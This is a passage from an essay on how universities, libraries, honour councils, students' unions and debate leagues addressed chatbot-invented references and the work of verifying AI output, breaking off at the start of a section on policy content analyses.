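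The clause is also easy to miss because a shorter web version of the principles leaves out all six items. Readers of that version learn that the tools have "significant limitations" but not that inaccuracy is one of them. The fourth principle, on academic rigour and integrity, concerns conduct policies that make clear where AI use is inappropriate and when students should acknowledge it, but it doesn't mention accuracy. The document that best supports this view among British universities therefore addresses error as part of education rather than academic integrity.

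UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidance on generative AI in education and research in September 2023. The World Economic Forum's *Generative AI has disrupted education* (2023) calls it the first global guidance of its kind. UNESCO addressed governments as well as universities. It urged them to regulate the technology, protect privacy and set an age limit for users, as TRT World's *UNESCO seeks regulation for GenAI use in education to protect data privacy* (2023) reports.

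UNESCO also wanted AI companies to take responsibility for "preventing the spread of disinformation and hate speech". This would make the companies partly responsible for dealing with false content, whereas the Russell Group made the user accountable. But disinformation usually means falsehoods spread on purpose, and an invented reference in an essay is normally an accident.

The European Commission presented the first version of its guidelines for researchers, research organisations and funding bodies on 20 March 2024. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes guidelines for responsible use of artificial intelligence in research* reports that they rest on four principles from existing European codes: reliability, honesty, respect and accountability. The Commission published the third version, *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), in May 2026.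 ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) describes the revision as "limited and technical".

One of the changes concerns error. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines* tells researchers that the new version puts more emphasis on their responsibility for a chatbot's output, and that they should "verify cited sources, factual claims and the content of summaries". A researcher who cites only real papers could still fail to meet this standard by relying on a chatbot's wrong summary of one of them.

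"From the start" is therefore more accurate for some libraries than for the sector bodies. The Russell Group's principles came months after its members' first bans, and the Commission's first guidelines came almost sixteen months after ChatGPT's release. Those guidelines are also addressed to researchers, so a doctoral student would have good reason to follow them, but a first-year undergraduate would probably never see them.

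### What invented references cost libraries

Library users have continued to ask for nonexistent articles. In *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, Ojala (2026) admits to having wrongly expected these requests to decline as the problem became better known. This is evidence that the warnings were ineffective, although nobody knows how many requests librarians would have received without them.

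The best available estimate, reported by Vergano in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* in December 2025, comes from the Library of Virginia, the state library in Richmond. The library estimated that ChatGPT had generated 15% of the reference questions it received by email. Only some of those questions contained invented references, so the share of requests for nonexistent works is lower. Sarah Falls, who runs the library's researcher services, said the library would ask people to vet their sources and disclose any that came from AI. It would probably also limit the time staff spend on verification.

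Some invented items take much longer to rule out than others. A librarian can check a journal article by opening the right issue and looking at the page. Even then, Emilia Marcyk, head of reference at Michigan State University Libraries, told WKAR (*Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, 2026), one can't prove definitively that a work doesn't exist, only that it is missing from where one would expect it. An unpublished letter or a government file may exist in a single copy in one archive. If a chatbot invents one, there is often no published list to check it against, and Falls said that the Library of Virginia's staff find these cases much harder.

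Users who cannot find a reference that a chatbot invented may also suspect the archive of hiding it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a heavily used research archive, publicly warned about invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even whole platforms. The ICRC's *Important notice* tells readers that a missing reference does not mean the organisation is withholding information. The notice overstates the problem when it claims that chatbots always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists, since they sometimes decline to answer. But its advice to start from the official catalogue or published scholarship is sound.

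Readers can also pick up invented references without using a chatbot. In the Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023), the librarian Rebecca Schneider describes a researcher who wanted a 1970s article by a noted legal historian. Schneider and a colleague looked for it in the journal, databases, printed indexes and the endnotes of the historian's books. It turned out that the researcher had found the reference in a 300-word post on a news website. Schneider concluded that ChatGPT had written the post, though the uploader had not disclosed this. Duke's advice not to ask ChatGPT for sources would not have protected this researcher.

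By 2026, references to works that did not exist were also appearing in peer-reviewed journals. Retraction Watch reported in March that Jessica Waite, a librarian at a hospital in Sheffield, England, had tried to find two references for a colleague and discovered that 12 of the 14 works cited in a paper in a Springer Nature journal did not exist. The paper's author said that an earlier draft, with references still to be verified, had gone to the journal by mistake. Librarians have long told students to trust peer-reviewed journals more than websites, and Waite said that such cases made it harder to teach people how to judge information.

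Ojala notes that invented references also show up in Google Scholar, so finding a title there does not prove that the article exists. Searching for the exact title helps but is not foolproof. Ojala also points out that AI is not to blame for every false reference, and gives the example of "O. Uplavici", a scientist who never existed. Someone who knew no Czech mistook the title of an 1887 paper, which means "About Dysentery", for its author's name, and the mistake lasted until 1938.

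In its 2026 advice on AI, the Library of Virginia acknowledges that outright falsehoods may be less common than in the early days of chatbots. But it also reports more email queries that seem to come from AI and often cite nonexistent materials. Librarians can receive more invented references even as chatbots improve, if the number of people using them for research grows faster than the error rate falls.

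Nearly all of this evidence comes from individual librarians' own writing or their comments to reporters. Jinio and Lastimosa, in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, found that reference work was shifting towards verification and correction, but their data were 19 Reddit comments from library workers, in threads the researchers had started. Researchers at SUNY Brockport, a public college in New York State, tried to collect more systematic data, and Edwards (2025) passed on their call for participants in August 2025 in *Survey on Academic Library Workers' Experiences with Requests for AI-Generated Articles*. The available evidence makes it clear that invented references waste librarians' time, but not how much.

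### Do students read the warnings?

The obvious objection is that library guides are not binding, so students can ignore them. The view counter on San Diego State's page about hallucinations stood at 40 after the page's April 2026 update, which is very few for a large university. Chatfield described to Hicks a student who needs ten citations, is rushing to finish the night before the deadline and gets the last few from ChatGPT. That student seems unlikely to check the library's advice on AI first.

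Defenders of the libraries can reply that the advice reaches students while they are doing research and need it. The student in the 8bitlibrarian transcript asked for help after failing to find an article. The librarian could then use the student's own reference to explain what had gone wrong. Page-view counts don't include such conversations. Chatfield also ran a workshop for faculty in spring 2023, which could influence many students who never visited a library website.

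I think this reply is right about the students who come to the library, but other students are more at risk of submitting an invented reference.

They asked for the article because they meant to read it, and the failed search would have made them suspicious even without a guide. A student who copies a reference straight into a bibliography has no reason to contact a librarian, so instructors are better placed to reach that student. Sarah Park, one of the two Duke librarians, told Hicks about a professor who had students produce ten citations with ChatGPT and then identified the inaccurate parts of each one.

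## The case that checking was left to the student

People who hold the third view accept that some library guides warned students that chatbots invent references, and that conduct rules held students responsible for any they used. They argue that universities still did too little, because students had to work out for themselves how to check a chatbot's answer, and often nobody asked whether they had done it.

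The argument has four premises:

- Universities warned students that chatbots make factual errors.
- They made students answerable for any errors that ended up in submitted work.
- They seldom taught students a way of checking.
- They seldom required students to check.

The early library posts, the Russell Group's principles and the Danish policies are good evidence that the warnings existed. The claim that universities seldom taught or required checking is harder to judge, because only counts of many documents can settle it. Individual documents do show that universities differ widely in what they offer beyond a warning.

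### Responsibility, with and without instructions

The University of Hartford's *GenAI Guiding Principles for Faculty and Students* (2025) explicitly make students responsible for "all content (ideas, facts, citations)", however they produced the work. Under this principle, the student with two invented references could not blame the chatbot. The principles warn in brackets that generative AI can produce untrue and hallucinatory content, but they do not explain how to find it. They leave AI policies to individual faculty members, who could add that advice.

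The University of Kentucky's *2025 Guidelines and Recommendations for Generative AI in Instructional Contexts*, first issued in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, contain a much fuller warning. The university warns that errors can affect summaries and concepts as well as citations, and describes "drift", in which small shifts in wording add up to a larger inaccuracy. It calls verification "a critical component of informed use" and wants students to review all AI output for accuracy.

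Kentucky then lists eight things that an effective course policy generally includes, such as a definition of generative AI, the consequences of misuse and a student-friendly tone. The list does not include how students should verify an answer. Kentucky's advice on documenting AI use covers the tool, the model, the date and the purpose, but not checking. It does suggest that instructors walk students through using AI for a particular task, which could include checking.

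The University of Reading, in England, puts its rules and its advice on separate pages. *Using Generative AI Tools at University*, which contains the rules, lists made-up references among the risks, but the only output it tells students to check carefully is computer code, before they run it on university systems. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and University Study*, a study guide, classes trusting an answer "without independent verification and fact checking" as unsafe or unethical use, but the university introduces the guide as "not a policy document".

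Teaching staff may also pass the job on. The University of Southampton's *Using GenAI for literature searching* describes the teacher's role as "signposting" students to library guidance, which the library wrote with students. This division of labour is sensible if students use the guidance. Southampton also gives teachers questions to encourage students to ask, including whether all the references are genuine.

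### The Luxembourg checklist

The University of Luxembourg's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative AI for Teaching and Learning* (16 February 2026) come closest to filling the gap. They end with a checklist for students to complete before submitting an assignment. Two of its thirteen main boxes concern accuracy. To tick them, students must have checked factual claims against reliable sources or course materials, and verified that each AI-cited source they relied on "exists and is relevant".

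Asking whether a source is "relevant" is a weak test, because an article on the right topic would pass even if it found the opposite of what the student wrote. The box on factual claims should catch that mistake. The checklist is also optional, and it lists what to check but not where to look.

Other parts of Luxembourg's guidelines have more force. They list citing non-existent sources supplied by AI, without verifying them, among the practices that may be misconduct. The minimum disclosure includes how the student verified and corrected the chatbot's output. Many universities, such as Kentucky, leave this out of their disclosure lists. Instructors may also ask for a student's prompts and evidence of verification, such as corrected references.

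Under the Luxembourg guidelines, an instructor can make students show that they checked, so universities do sometimes require it. But the instructor doesn't have to ask, and the guidelines appeared more than three years after ChatGPT was released.

### What SIFT, ROBOT and CLEAR are for

Yang and Lackie, two librarians at Rider University in New Jersey, surveyed 80 library websites and guides on AI literacy in *Teaching Students to Doubt the Machine* (2026). They listed 16 named approaches to evaluation, most of them acronyms, and concluded that the traditional checklists may be outdated for AI-generated content. SIFT, ROBOT and CLEAR illustrate the problem, because their inventors designed them for three different purposes.

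SIFT stands for stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist, had taught these four moves for reading web pages since 2017 and set them out in *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019). Check Please's *SIFT* traces them to Stanford research on "lateral reading", professional fact-checkers' habit of leaving a page to consult other sources. Caulfield wanted to replace checklists such as the CRAAP test, which covers a source's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose.

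Investigating the source doesn't help much with a chatbot's sentence, which has no author or publisher to look up. The other moves still work, because a student can find trusted coverage of the same claim, or trace it to the cited research and check whether the paper, in Caulfield's words, "really said that".

Caulfield has since proposed a version of SIFT for chatbots. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* (Caulfield), the "I" becomes "investigate the evidence", and the user asks the chatbot follow-up questions about the evidence for and against a claim. This should produce better material than a bare answer, but someone still has to open the sources. A worksheet from Western University, in Ontario, similarly adapts the tracing step by having students ask the chatbot for links and citations and then judge whether these match the information. This works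 only if students read the linked sources.

The ROBOT test is older than ChatGPT. Amanda Wheatley and Sandy Hervieux, librarians at McGill University in Montreal, created it for workshops that began in March 2020. The letters stand for reliability, objective, bias, ownership and type. *Separating Artificial Intelligence from Science Fiction* describes how workshop participants practised on newspaper articles about AI. The test was meant for judging such articles and the technology they discussed, and McGill's guide *Artificial Intelligence* still presents it as a tool for reading about AI applications.

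Yang and Lackie found that some libraries use the ROBOT test to evaluate a chatbot's output. Students who apply the test to ChatGPT ask who owns the chatbot, what might bias it and what type of AI it is. These are reasonable questions about a product, but the answers don't show whether a particular reference is real or invented.

CLEAR, a method for writing prompts that the librarian Leo Lo published in 2023, stands for concise, logical, explicit, adaptive and reflective. Only the reflective step comes close to checking. For that step, the University of Calgary's *Prompting effectively* tells users to keep evaluating the output's accuracy and to use what they learn to adjust their approach in future. MacEwan University, in Edmonton, describes the step as "continuous evaluation and improvement of prompts". Neither description explains how to check whether an answer is accurate.

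Of the three, then, only SIFT has steps that check a claim. ROBOT checks a tool and CLEAR improves a prompt.

Some universities do teach students to check both the source and the claim attached to it. Abertay University in Scotland tells students to separate the factual claims in an answer from suggestions and interpretations, verify the important ones externally, and make sure that the evidence supports "the precise claim being made". It warns that evaluating a source does not validate the chatbot's use of it, because the chatbot may have attached a good source to the wrong claim. The University of Utah tells students to verify that a source exists and that the AI has described it accurately.

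Libraries also borrow this advice from one another. The University of Nevada, Reno, credits a University of Maryland guide for part of its page. Kalamazoo College, in Michigan, seems to have borrowed from Maryland too, since its instructions send students to "UMD Discover". The people who taught checking were mostly librarians and study advisers rather than the writers of rules.

### Checking one reference

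This example is fictional, including everything the student finds. A chatbot tells a student that "students who take notes by hand get higher exam marks than students who type". It cites a 2019 article by two psychologists, with a title, journal, page numbers and DOI.

The student first looks for the article. UAGC, an online university in the United States, recommends searching for the DOI and being wary if it fails or leads to something else. Here the DOI leads to an article about sleep. That is a bad sign but not proof, because a real article can be cited with the wrong DOI. The student next searches Google Scholar for the title in quotation marks, as the University of Phoenix advises, and then looks for the journal.

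A student checking a citation has to find the article as well as the journal. Marek, who answers questions for the Purdue Global library, demonstrates this with a reference to a 2003 article about genetically modified organisms. The library has the journal, which Marek calls "hopeful", but the student then has to look for the article. In the note-taking example, the student finds an article with the right title on the journal's website. Phoenix would have called the citation a likely hallucination if there had been no trace of the article anywhere.

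The student then compares the details and finds that the authors and title match, but the article came out in 2016 and has a different DOI. The student corrects both. Many people would stop here, with a real article and an accurate reference.

According to the article, the psychologists had 60 students watch a lecture and answer questions about it half an hour later. Those who had taken notes by hand answered more of the questions correctly. The psychologists did not look at exam marks, so the chatbot's sentence goes well beyond their findings. Abertay University warns that AI summaries can make findings sound broader or more certain than they were.

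Finally, the student looks for the claim elsewhere. The University of Nevada, Reno, suggests asking "who can verify this information?" and accepts a quick Google or Wikipedia search when little is at stake. For an essay on study habits, the student looks for other research on note-taking and finds a larger study from 2021 in which the two groups did equally well. The student then has to replace the chatbot's sentence with one reporting that handwriting helped in one small experiment and made no difference in a later, larger one.

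The times below are rough estimates, not measurements, and assume a journal article that the student can open through the library.

| Step | Time | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the DOI, title and journal | 2 to 5 minutes | The work does not exist |
| Compare authors, year, pages and DOI | 1 minute | The work exists but the reference is wrong |
| Read the relevant parts of the work | 15 minutes to an hour | The work does not support the sentence |
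| Look for the claim in other sources | 10 minutes to an hour | The work supports the sentence but other evidence contradicts it |

Checking that all the references in a 20-reference essay are real and correct would take one to two hours. Reading them would take 5 to 20 hours, not counting any search for other evidence. A rule telling students to "verify" AI output could mean either, and students in a hurry will presumably choose the quicker one. Yang and Lackie agree that checking answers in library databases is very time-consuming, and report that students do not think it practical.

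Yang and Lackie say that checking one chatbot's answer with another is increasingly popular, but point out that chatbots trained on much the same internet text may have the same blind spots. Abertay likewise tells students not to treat a similar answer from another AI tool as proof that the first is correct.

### Rules that depend on compliance

Even a clear instruction to read every source works only if students follow it. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, divide changes to assessment into discursive and structural ones. Discursive changes, which include instructions of this kind, tell students what they may do and rely on them to understand and comply. Structural changes alter the task itself, so their success does not depend on compliance.

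Corbin and colleagues' main example of a discursive change is the "traffic light" system, which labels assignments by how much AI students may use. Drivers stop at red lights partly because someone enforces them, but a red label does not prevent a student from using ChatGPT. Corbin and colleagues call the resulting false sense of security an "enforcement illusion".

Their argument concerns assessment validity, meaning whether a piece of work shows what the student can do, rather than factual error, so it applies only partly to checking. Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, summarises the three assumptions they criticise: that students understand the rule, that they comply voluntarily, and that the university can tell whether they did.

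An instruction to verify everything is hard for students to understand and follow, given the difference between one hour and 20 hours. But a marker can look up a reference in a few minutes and find that the work doesn't exist, whereas they usually can't tell from a paragraph who wrote it. So a university can enforce a rule against invented references much more easily than a ban on chatbots, as long as markers check the references. It's harder to catch a real article that doesn't support the sentence citing it, because the marker also has to read the article.

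A structural change would make checking part of the marked work. The University of Luxembourg suggests assignments in which students verify a chatbot's claims, replace weak or fabricated references and document the evidence they used. The professor who went through ChatGPT's faulty citations with a class did something similar in 2023. If the marks depend on finding the errors, a student who skips the checking will do badly. A student could still give the whole task to another chatbot, so adding a short oral defence, which Luxembourg also suggests for written work, would make the assignment more secure.

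Carrigan, who ran a large postgraduate programme, doubts that universities can follow each student's process at scale, because this requires small classes and stable relationships with teachers. With large cohorts, teachers have to use digital platforms, which weakens the security the approach was meant to provide. Carrigan also thinks the article is too dismissive of clear rules. If most students want to learn and to follow the rules, telling them the rules is useful and lets teachers and students talk openly about AI.

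This defence of instructions works better for factual error than for cheating. A student who has a chatbot write an essay gets what they wanted by breaking the rule, whereas one who submits an invented reference has saved only a few minutes and would usually rather have known it was invented. Clear instructions on checking could therefore do a lot of good without any enforcement. Unfortunately, Hartford and Kentucky did not include them.

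### A duty older than chatbots

Defenders of the universities can reply that students needed no new instructions, because checking sources was always the researcher's duty and universities already taught it. The history supports them. Wheatley and Hervieux date the term "information literacy" to 1974. By 1989 the American Library Association had defined an information-literate person as someone able to "locate, evaluate, and use effectively" the information they need. Caulfield's four moves were being taught in classrooms five years before ChatGPT. On this view, Hartford's principle restates an old obligation for students who might think it no longer applies when they use a chatbot.

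The reply is right about reading, because a student who reads every source before citing it cannot cite one that doesn't exist, and will usually notice when a source doesn't support the sentence citing it. The 5 to 20 hours in the example above are mostly work the student should have done anyway.

But the older teaching assumed that the student already had a source. Someone who found an article in a library database could assume it existed and go straight to judging its author, date and publisher. The University of Maryland's 2024 online module *Assess Content* tells students that many of their fact-checking skills still apply but that "some of them will have to change", because they can't judge an AI answer by the credibility of its author.

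Yang and Lackie ran into this when they tested five chatbots. They asked whether China could have defeated Japan in the Second World War without American help, and then asked for sources. Microsoft's Copilot listed books and official histories, which a student could look up and read. Claude gave no sources and replied that it could not trace its answer to particular books, so a student would have to find the evidence themselves. The CRAAP test would be of little use for either answer, since neither had an author or a date.

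The reply also assumes that the student is able to check. An experienced researcher may notice that a citation in their own field looks odd, but a first-year student who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar theory often can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. The University of Reading has students consider whether they know enough to fact-check an answer, and the University of Luxembourg rates it as high risk to rely on AI for claims one cannot verify. Abertay University tells students not to rely on an answer if accuracy matters and they can't verify an important part of it, and to go to an original source or ask a tutor instead.

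## What student bodies wrote and asked for

In January 2023, as universities were announcing bans, a class of 47 undergraduates at Boston University began writing its own rules on ChatGPT. Elsewhere, students on honour councils, which judge cheating cases, wrote or interpreted rules, and students' unions drew up demands. These groups wrote mostly about authorship or fairness, and usually gave accuracy only a sentence or two.

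### A policy written in class

Brown reports in *Student-Designed Policy on Use of Generative AI Adopted by CDS Faculty* that Wesley Wildman, a professor of philosophy, theology and ethics, dropped the lesson plan for a course on data and ethics and had the students write a policy on AI text generation instead. They started on 24 January and worked on it in every class until they reached a consensus. Boston University's *Policy on the Use of AI Text Generation* (2023) lists all 47 students as authors.

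Under the policy, students credit a chatbot whenever they use one, even if only for ideas. For papers and take-home assignments, they include an appendix with the entire exchange and an explanation of how and why they used the chatbot. The reasons the class suggested include "to handle mounting stress."

The students also wrote rules for their professor. Under these rules, the professor should start students who declare chatbot use from a lower baseline than those who declare none, run detection tools, and give as little as zero for work that merely reproduces a chatbot's output. Accuracy comes up only once, in a rule that the professor should give higher marks to students who correct a chatbot's factual errors. For example, a student who found that two of a chatbot's five references did not exist could replace them, show the correction in the appendix, and get credit. Few university rules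 from that spring gave students this incentive to check.

Students have less reason to disclose, because a student who hides chatbot use keeps the higher baseline unless a detector catches them. The class recognized this problem and acknowledged that parts of the policy were unenforceable and depended on goodwill.

The policy was at first meant only for Wildman's own class. Boston University announced that its Faculty of Computing & Data Sciences had unanimously adopted a version of it in March 2023, after a public forum and changes suggested by staff. Welker described this version as nonbinding in *Academic unit at BU adopts guidelines for use of generative AI*. According to the Boston Globe's *BU creates standards for chatbots in the classroom* (2023), Wildman believed it was the first policy of its kind that students and faculty had agreed on together.

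Boston University's later *Generative AI Guidelines for Classroom Use* recommends that instructors tell students they are responsible for verifying any AI-generated content. This makes checking a duty, whereas the students had treated correcting errors as work that deserved marks.

### Students on Stanford's conduct board

Stanford's Board on Conduct Affairs adopted guidance on 16 February 2023 that had more force than the Boston policy because it interprets the Honor Code. It is harder to tell how much students contributed to this guidance, because the charter that gives them six of the board's fifteen seats dates from May 2023 and may not reflect who was on the board in February.

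That year, Stanford's Faculty Senate moved to allow supervised exams, although the Undergraduate Senate had voted against them. The Stanford Daily's *President approves new Honor Code, updating 102-year-old policy* described this as the end of a 102-year precedent of students and faculty working together on academic integrity.

Stanford University's guidance covers permission and disclosure but not accuracy. On the guidance page, the university's conduct office also recommends that instructors give students clear notice if they may use detection software. Two years later, in January 2025, after a university committee reported on AI, the student Kathy Shao said the report could have been clearer about when using AI for inspiration "blurs into plagiarism", according to The Stanford Daily's *Committee proposes ‘golden rule’ in AI use* (2025).

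### Honour councils

Students run the honour system at some American colleges, so their interpretation of its rules can decide cheating cases. At Rice University in Texas, the honour system's constitution makes the student body "directly responsible" for the system (Rice University, 2023). On 11 April 2023 Rice's Honor Council emailed all undergraduates an amendment against using AI software without citation. Pedro Ribeiro, a council member, said the administration had played no part in the decision (The Rice Thresher, *Honor Council limits use of ChatGPT*, 2023). A month earlier he had told The Rice Thresher (2023) that the council treated ChatGPT "as any other source", which students must cite if they use its ideas.

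Rice University's *Academic Fraud and the Honor System* (2023) includes the council's sentence on AI under plagiarism. The booklet also lists false citation as a separate offence, which covers crediting material to a source the student did not get it from. That offence would seem to cover a sentence credited to an invented article, but the booklet doesn't apply it to that case.

The amendment also left students free to use AI for their own study. Maya Irish, a history professor who asks students to find and read articles for their research, objected that having AI summarise those articles "defeats the purpose of education". A student studying privately can also believe a wrong summary that no one else sees.

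Even the rule on permission became less clear. The 2023 email gave professors the right to forbid AI. In September 2024, The Rice Thresher's *Students given Grammarly AI as Honor Council adapts* (2024) described the council's decision as allowing ChatGPT with citation and the instructor's permission. If a professor said nothing about AI, a student could use ChatGPT under the first version but not the second.

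Students run the University of Virginia's honour system entirely (The Cavalier Daily, 2026), and its Honor Committee saw no need for an amendment. The committee explained that it prohibits lying, cheating and stealing without listing examples, and that cheating means breaching the limits a professor has set. The provost passed this statement on to faculty in the university's *New Task Force will Consider Generative AI and Teaching & Learning*. A student who believed that two invented references were real has not obviously lied, and has cheated only if the professor's rules covered the case.

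The Cavalier Daily (2023) reported that a task force of academics and the chair of Virginia's committee had recommended keeping AI detectors out of honour proceedings. By January 2024 the committee had chosen not to use detector results as evidence, according to a column in The Cavalier Daily (2024).

Students have the most control at Haverford College, in Pennsylvania, where only students write, ratify and apply the code. *Fall Plenary 2025* (Smith-Hiebert, Fanning and colleagues, 2025) describes a mass meeting on 9 November 2025 where they debated returning to a student-authored version. *The Honor Code* (Students' Association of Haverford College, 2025) lists having AI write an assignment as an example of plagiarism, and forbids any use of AI that a course has prohibited or that "damages the learning of oneself or others". The code has no clause on false content, but it explains that citing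 sources lets readers trace a piece of work, which they cannot do with an invented reference.

Individual cases show the same priorities. Bryn Mawr SGA's *Abstracts Fall 2025* (2025) summarises one in which "Professor Merlin" noticed that an essay by "Student Arthur" (both pseudonyms) had an unfamiliar writing style and no citations. Several AI detectors gave scores above 90%, but the Honor Board did not have to rely on them because Arthur admitted to presenting an AI-written essay as original work. Campus Times' *Is using ChatGPT academically dishonest* (2024) reports that Emily Bonanno, chief justice of the University of Rochester's student judicial council, complained that people were using ChatGPT "practically like Google". Her concern was academic honesty, although using a chatbot this way is also likely to produce false answers.

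Valparaiso University, in Indiana, is a partial exception. A student chairs the executive board of its Honor Council, alongside a librarian and two professors. In Valparaiso University's *What Faculty Need to Know About AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2023), the council wrote about students who used AI "without attribution" and advised faculty not to rely on detectors. In Rutz's *Valpo's Honor Code and AI* (2025), the board described cases with fake sources and a paper based on an interview with someone from an organisation that turned out not to exist. Its first piece of advice to faculty was to check the sources in every research paper. Checking sources is also a good way to catch errors, but the board recommended it to help faculty prove unauthorised AI use.

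Honour council members were still working out how to classify AI use in November 2025, when more than 60 students and advisers from 18 colleges met at Davidson College, in North Carolina. In *ChatGPA*, Johnson (2025) quotes Lillian Regal, a student at Bowdoin College, asking, "Is AI plagiarism?" Yeseo Lim, from Bryn Mawr, thought that much depended on the aim of the assignment. In Lim's view, having ChatGPT do the writing is cheating if students are meant to practise writing, but help with the prose may be acceptable if they are meant to analyse a problem.

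### What students' unions asked for

Students' unions lobby universities but can't discipline anyone for using a chatbot in coursework, so their documents are better evidence of what students wanted than of what the rules were.

The European Students' Union (ESU), a federation of national unions, has published three texts on AI. Its *Resolution on the AI advances and its impact on higher education* (May 2023) criticised universities for rushing to deal with plagiarism and for treating students as wrongdoers. It opposed bans and called for training for students and staff and a duty to declare AI use. It also mentioned that AI sometimes produces "absurd outputs", mostly as a reason not to let it make decisions about people.

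According to ESU's activity report, its general assembly adopted a longer text, the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in Tallinn in November 2023. The statement has the clearest advice on checking of any of these documents. ESU warned that information from AI is not always accurate and "should always be checked", and wanted universities to train people to examine sources and cross-verify facts. It also suggested being suspicious of content that lacks proper citations. This helps when an answer has no citations, but could mislead a student who receives an invented reference that looks proper.

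ESU wrote much less about false answers in its *Statement on AI and Digitalisation* (June 2026), which is mainly about rights, governance and inequality. ESU did argue that without proper teaching about AI, universities risk shifting responsibility for appropriate use onto students who lack the means to meet it. This supports the view that universities left too much to students, though checking answers is only part of appropriate use.

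Unions and student governments in several countries made similar demands:

- **Clear rules:** The Winona State University Student Senate, in Minnesota, wanted professors to put their AI policies on every syllabus from autumn 2026. A motion for an all-student vote at the University of Warwick, published by Warwick SU (2026), would have the union lobby for every department to publicise where students may use AI in assignments.
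- **Protection from false accusation:** In 2026 ESU called on universities to abandon "black box" detectors, whose results students cannot properly contest. The Boston University class had wanted its professor to use detectors, but that was in early 2023, before universities had much experience with them.
- **Access:** In its 2024 statement ESU wanted universities to secure the relevant tools for all students, whatever their means. It opposed prohibiting AI in any assessment that allows computers and the internet, as long as the tools are free to everyone taking it.
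- **Training:** ESU asked for this in all three texts. At the University of Birmingham's students' union, the sustainability officer, Max Williams, said students needed to learn how to use AI and not just how to reference it, according to the Guild of Students' *Action Group Minutes* (2025). Williams was thinking mostly of ethical and environmental costs.

Students disagreed about access. The Warwick motion would have the union lobby the university not to promote AI tools at all. University of Galway Students' Union's *Use of AI* (2025) cites ethical and environmental grounds for barring the union's officers from using generative AI in their work, including in replies to students' cases. A union that wants less AI on campus has less reason to ask for lessons in checking AI's answers. The Warwick motion mentions accuracy only to say that checking AI's work can add to people's workload.

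*GCU AI Tool Procurement*, from the GCU Students' Association, makes the most direct demand about error. It calls on Glasgow Caledonian University to pause its purchase of an AI tool and publish how it will assess the candidate tools, including their hallucination rates. It also calls for mandatory training before anyone gets access. Most rules make students check a chatbot's answers one at a time, but this proposal would also make the university consider how often a tool is wrong before giving it to students.

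Unions' practical advice can be narrower than their demands. Queen Mary Students' Union's *Using AI at Queen Mary* advises students in doubt to ask whether the work is "genuinely my own". A student who had rewritten everything themselves could honestly answer yes, even if the essay was full of a chatbot's factual errors.

Few of these documents have much on accuracy, and several have nothing. This doesn't show that students were unconcerned about false answers, since an honour code is a natural place to define cheating, and a student worried about errors might have stopped trusting the chatbot.

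### Why debaters may not cite a chatbot

The National Speech & Debate Association, which serves American middle and high schools, adopted a different rule for competitive debate. Because of the schools it serves, most of its debaters are younger than university students. Its Competition Rules Board, rather than the debaters, wrote the rule and passed it 8–0 on 28 March 2023, two weeks before Rice's amendment, according to the *Competition Rules Board March Meeting Minutes* (2023).

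In its rules for the 2026 national tournament, the National Speech & Debate Association states that generative AI "should not be cited as a source" in debate events. Debaters may use it to guide them to "articles, ideas, and sources", but "the original source of any quoted or paraphrased evidence must be available if requested".

ESU's 2024 statement said that AI is not a source, but that students should cite it as a tool so that readers can see how they worked. This position falls between the rule at Rice, where students who used ChatGPT's ideas had to cite it, and the rule for debaters, who must not cite it because the citation would give the opponent nothing to examine.

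The rule gets its force from the general rules on evidence in the National Speech & Debate Association's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026). Suppose a debater reads out a statistic that a chatbot attributed to an invented article:

1. The opponent asks to see the original, and the debater can't produce it.
2. The opponent formally alleges "non-existent evidence", and the judge stops the round to examine the material.
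3. If the judge agrees, the debater loses the round and faces disqualification from the tournament. Producing the source within 20 minutes of the end of the round may avert the disqualification, but the loss stands.
4. If the judge finds no violation, the opponent who made the allegation loses instead.

Debaters are responsible for the accuracy of all the evidence they present, even if someone else gathered it, so neither honestly believing a statistic nor admitting that it came from a chatbot would be a defence. "Non-existent evidence" also includes a real source that does not contain what the debater cited, and a paraphrase must be traceable to marked lines in the original. The rules therefore require both that a source exists and that it supports the claim.

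Such a rule works because of the contest's format. An opponent wants to win, has probably researched the same topic, and can demand a source within minutes of hearing the evidence. The debater who used the evidence has to produce it, so most of the effort of checking falls on that side. The penalty for a failed allegation discourages opponents from challenging everything. A university marker with a pile of essays, by contrast, has to search for the references and gains nothing personally from doing so.

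The debate rules are stricter about representing sources accurately than about whether the sources are right. A debater who accurately quotes a badly designed study breaks no rule, and the opponent has to challenge the study in argument. The association also regulates authorship. In events where competitors must write their own speeches, it forbids quoting or paraphrasing a chatbot, except to illustrate a point in a speech about AI.

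UIL (2025), the league that runs school contests in Texas, has a similar rule. It does not accept a chatbot's report as evidence and gives text read from one no more weight than "a debater's own assertions". It points to court rulings as confirmation that AI citations can be unreliable or refer to sources that don't exist, and warns that falsifying evidence can lead to disqualification.

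## What counts of policy texts show

A debating rule or an honour code shows what one organisation wrote. Universities have published so many documents on chatbots that anyone could pick a few to support any of the three views. Researchers can avoid this problem with content analysis, in which they collect many documents by a fixed procedure, record which topics each one covers (called coding), and count the results.

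The counts differ on whether plagiarism or error gets more attention. Two large counts from 2023 have no separate figure for accuracy. In *Assessing the Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Ullah, Bin Naeem and Kamel Boulos (2024) found that leading universities addressed checking a chatbot's output slightly more often than academic integrity. Much of the difference comes from which documents the researchers collected and how they divided the topics.

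### Guidelines for instructors in 2023

Moorhouse, Yeo and Wan (2023), in *Generative AI tools and assessment*, searched the websites of the top 50 universities in the Times Higher Education ranking. By 15 June 2023, 30 of them had public guidelines on generative AI. The researchers kept the 23 whose guidelines were for instructors and covered the whole institution, and left out blogs, news items and advice for researchers. Fifteen of the 23 were American.

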